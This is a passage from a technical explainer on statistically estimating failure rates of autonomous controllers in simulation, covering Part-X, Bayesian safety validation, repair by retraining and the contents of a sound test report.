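5. Cut the remaining regions in half and return to step 2.
6. Meanwhile, keep spending some runs on the labelled regions, and withdraw a label if new results contradict it.
7. Stop when every region has a label or is too small to cut, or when the budget runs out.

The program then adds up the volume where the models predict possible failures. Pedrielli and colleagues tested this on the F-16 at several starting altitudes, with 50 repeats each. The shares below are in millionths of the space.

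| Starting altitude | Repeats with a failure | Estimated failing share | Upper limit | Share from random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 of 50 | 687 | 702 | 679 |
| 2,338.0 ft | 35 of 50 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 of 50 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 of 50 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 2,350 ft | 0 of 50 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0 |

In both the 2,338.5-foot and 2,350-foot rows, an ordinary search would report "no failure found", but Part-X estimates a failing share about 750 times larger at the lower altitude. The closest run there cleared the ground by 0.06 feet, compared with 11.6 feet at the higher altitude.

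The estimates are accurate when failures fill a measurable part of the space, as at 2,300 feet. Near the limit of safety they look too high, at about twice the random-sampling estimate for 2,338.0 feet and five times for 2,338.2 feet. The random-sampling estimates seem to rest on 250,000 runs per repeat. Random sampling found failures in 15 repeats at 2,338.0 feet, so if 250,000 had been the total across all repeats, there would have been at least 60 failures per million runs. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but the estimates could be too low for another system.

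The upper limits take a long time to compute, because Pedrielli and colleagues calculated them from all 50 repeats of the search. At ten minutes per run, 50 searches of 5,000 runs would take almost five years. A single search would take about 35 days and give an estimate, but it wouldn't show how much that estimate varies between repeats.

The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the estimates. It limits the share of a region that carries the wrong label to

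(ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n

Here n is the number of runs in the region, α is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and p is a probability from the region's model. With 100 runs, α = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the limit is 14%. The proof also assumes that the tester knows the correct length scales, but in practice the program estimates them. The proof therefore does not support the precision of the figures of a few millionths, which are predictions of the fitted models.

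Part-X is still in use, but the 2026 contest measured only how quickly it found failures, so those results can't be used to judge its volume estimates. For an approver, Part-X's most practical output is the list of undecided regions, which shows where to run the next simulations.

### Bayesian safety validation: estimating a failure rate

Part-X treats every setting as equally important. Bayesian safety validation instead estimates the failure rate in use, so the tester has to supply the probability p(e) of each setting. The method needs only a pass or fail from each run, which is helpful when a requirement has no natural margin. Its GP predicts the probability of failure, and each round adds three runs:

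- a setting where the model is very uncertain, to find new failing regions
- a setting close to the predicted border between passing and failing, to locate that border
- a random setting from the predicted failing region, drawn in proportion to its likelihood

The first two choices favour likely settings early on, and this preference fades as the search continues. At the end, the program evaluates the model on a fine grid and computes

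P_fail ≈ Σ p(eⱼ) g(eⱼ) / Σ p(eⱼ)

where g is 1 if the model predicts a failure at grid point eⱼ and 0 otherwise. With two parameters the grid has 250,000 points, and none of them needs a simulator run.

The runway test varied the aircraft's angle of approach and its distance from the runway. The estimate of the failure rate settled at 0.58% after just over 400 runs. At that rate, 999 plain random runs would produce only about six failures on average. Plain random sampling would need about 17,000 runs to estimate the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

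The runway detector's true failure rate is unknown, so the method's accuracy has to be judged on test functions with known answers. On three such functions, each with two parameters, the average error after 999 runs was below 1%. A test with 90 runs shows why the method needs all three choices. Together they gave an error of 3.6%. Refining the border alone gave 94%, because the search settled on one failing region and never found the other. Exploration alone gave 4.4% but found far fewer failures.

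The estimate's accuracy depends on the model's predictions for settings that nobody has run. A tester can check these predictions by drawing settings at random, according to p(e), from the region the model predicts to be safe, and running them. For the runway detector, it would take more than 500 such runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that missed failures add no more than 0.58 percentage points to the estimate. Approval should not be based on the estimate without this check, which takes about half as much simulation as the original search.

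In 2023 the method's developers were using it to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. But in 2025 Zhao and colleagues still listed when to stop testing and how much risk remains among the open questions of scenario-based testing. They note that tests from separate parts of the space can be used to estimate an overall failure rate if the assessor knows how often each part occurs. For example, a region that accounts for 2% of driving and fails in 30% of cases adds 0.6 percentage points to that rate. A tester could weight the regions of Part-X in the same way.

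### Repair, and why the search must start again

Engineers can often trace a failure in a hand-written controller to a line of code, but repairing a learned controller usually means training it further. They add the failing settings to its training scenarios, along with similar ones so that it doesn't just memorise a few cases. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes Scenic, a language in which a short program can generate many versions of a rare scene, such as a disabled car blocking the road, as extra training data.

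Passing the old counterexamples is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose the retrained braking controller uses its long delay only below 16.9 m/s instead of 18. Every failure at friction 0.6 between 15 and 20 m/s disappears, including the one the tester reported, but at friction 0.5 the car still fails between 16 and 16.9 m/s. A better test is to keep some counterexamples out of training and check whether the new controller passes those too.

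Training can also make a controller fail in situations it used to handle. Xu and colleagues showed this in their parking test, although they used ordinary training, not retraining to fix particular failures. Ghosh and colleagues ended their experiments once the search had found its counterexamples, so their results don't show how many of those failures retraining would remove.

After any repair, the tester should run the whole search again with new random settings, because a controller that had learned only the old settings would pass if they were repeated. Old results can help choose the first new runs, much as results from a fast simulator do, but only runs of the repaired controller count as evidence about it.

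Some repairs reduce risk more than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Removing many such faults may reduce the risk less than removing one that causes failures often. For the braking car, cutting the delay from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds lowers the failing share of the space from 38% to 26%. No controller could bring it below 21%, so the only way to get lower is to drive more slowly.

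### What a sound report states

An approver should be able to find each of these items in the report. The entries for the braking car are invented.

| Item | What the report should state | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and requirement | The exact version tested and the formula for robustness | Version 3; 50 m minus stopping distance |
| Ranges | The limits of every parameter and the reason for them | 15 to 25 m/s and friction 0.3 to 0.9, from road data |
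| Simulators | What each one leaves out, and which one produced each failure | The cheap one has no delay and caps braking at 5 m/s² |
| Budget | Runs in each simulator, how many were random, and total time | 150 cheap and 50 accurate runs, 40 of the 200 random |
| Seeds | How many times the tester repeated the search, and how many repeats found a failure | 10 repeats, 7 with a failure |
| Random baseline | What random sampling found with the same computing time | A failure in 4 of 10 repeats |
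| Reruns | How many failures the tester reran, how many were real, and whether the cost includes the reruns | 30 rerun, 24 real, cost included |
| Hardware | Which cases the tester replayed, how often, and with what result | 2 failures and 2 safe cases, 5 times each |
| Likelihood | The source of the probabilities, and the most likely failure found | One year of speed records; 22.5 m/s at friction 0.65 |
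| Groups | How many different kinds of failure there are, with an example of each | Late braking; speed too high for the road |
| Model check | How often results fell within two predicted standard deviations | 93% of guided runs |
| If the search found nothing | The lowest margin, where it occurred, and what the random runs alone can rule out | 1.2 m at 21 m/s; failures in more than 7.2% of the space |
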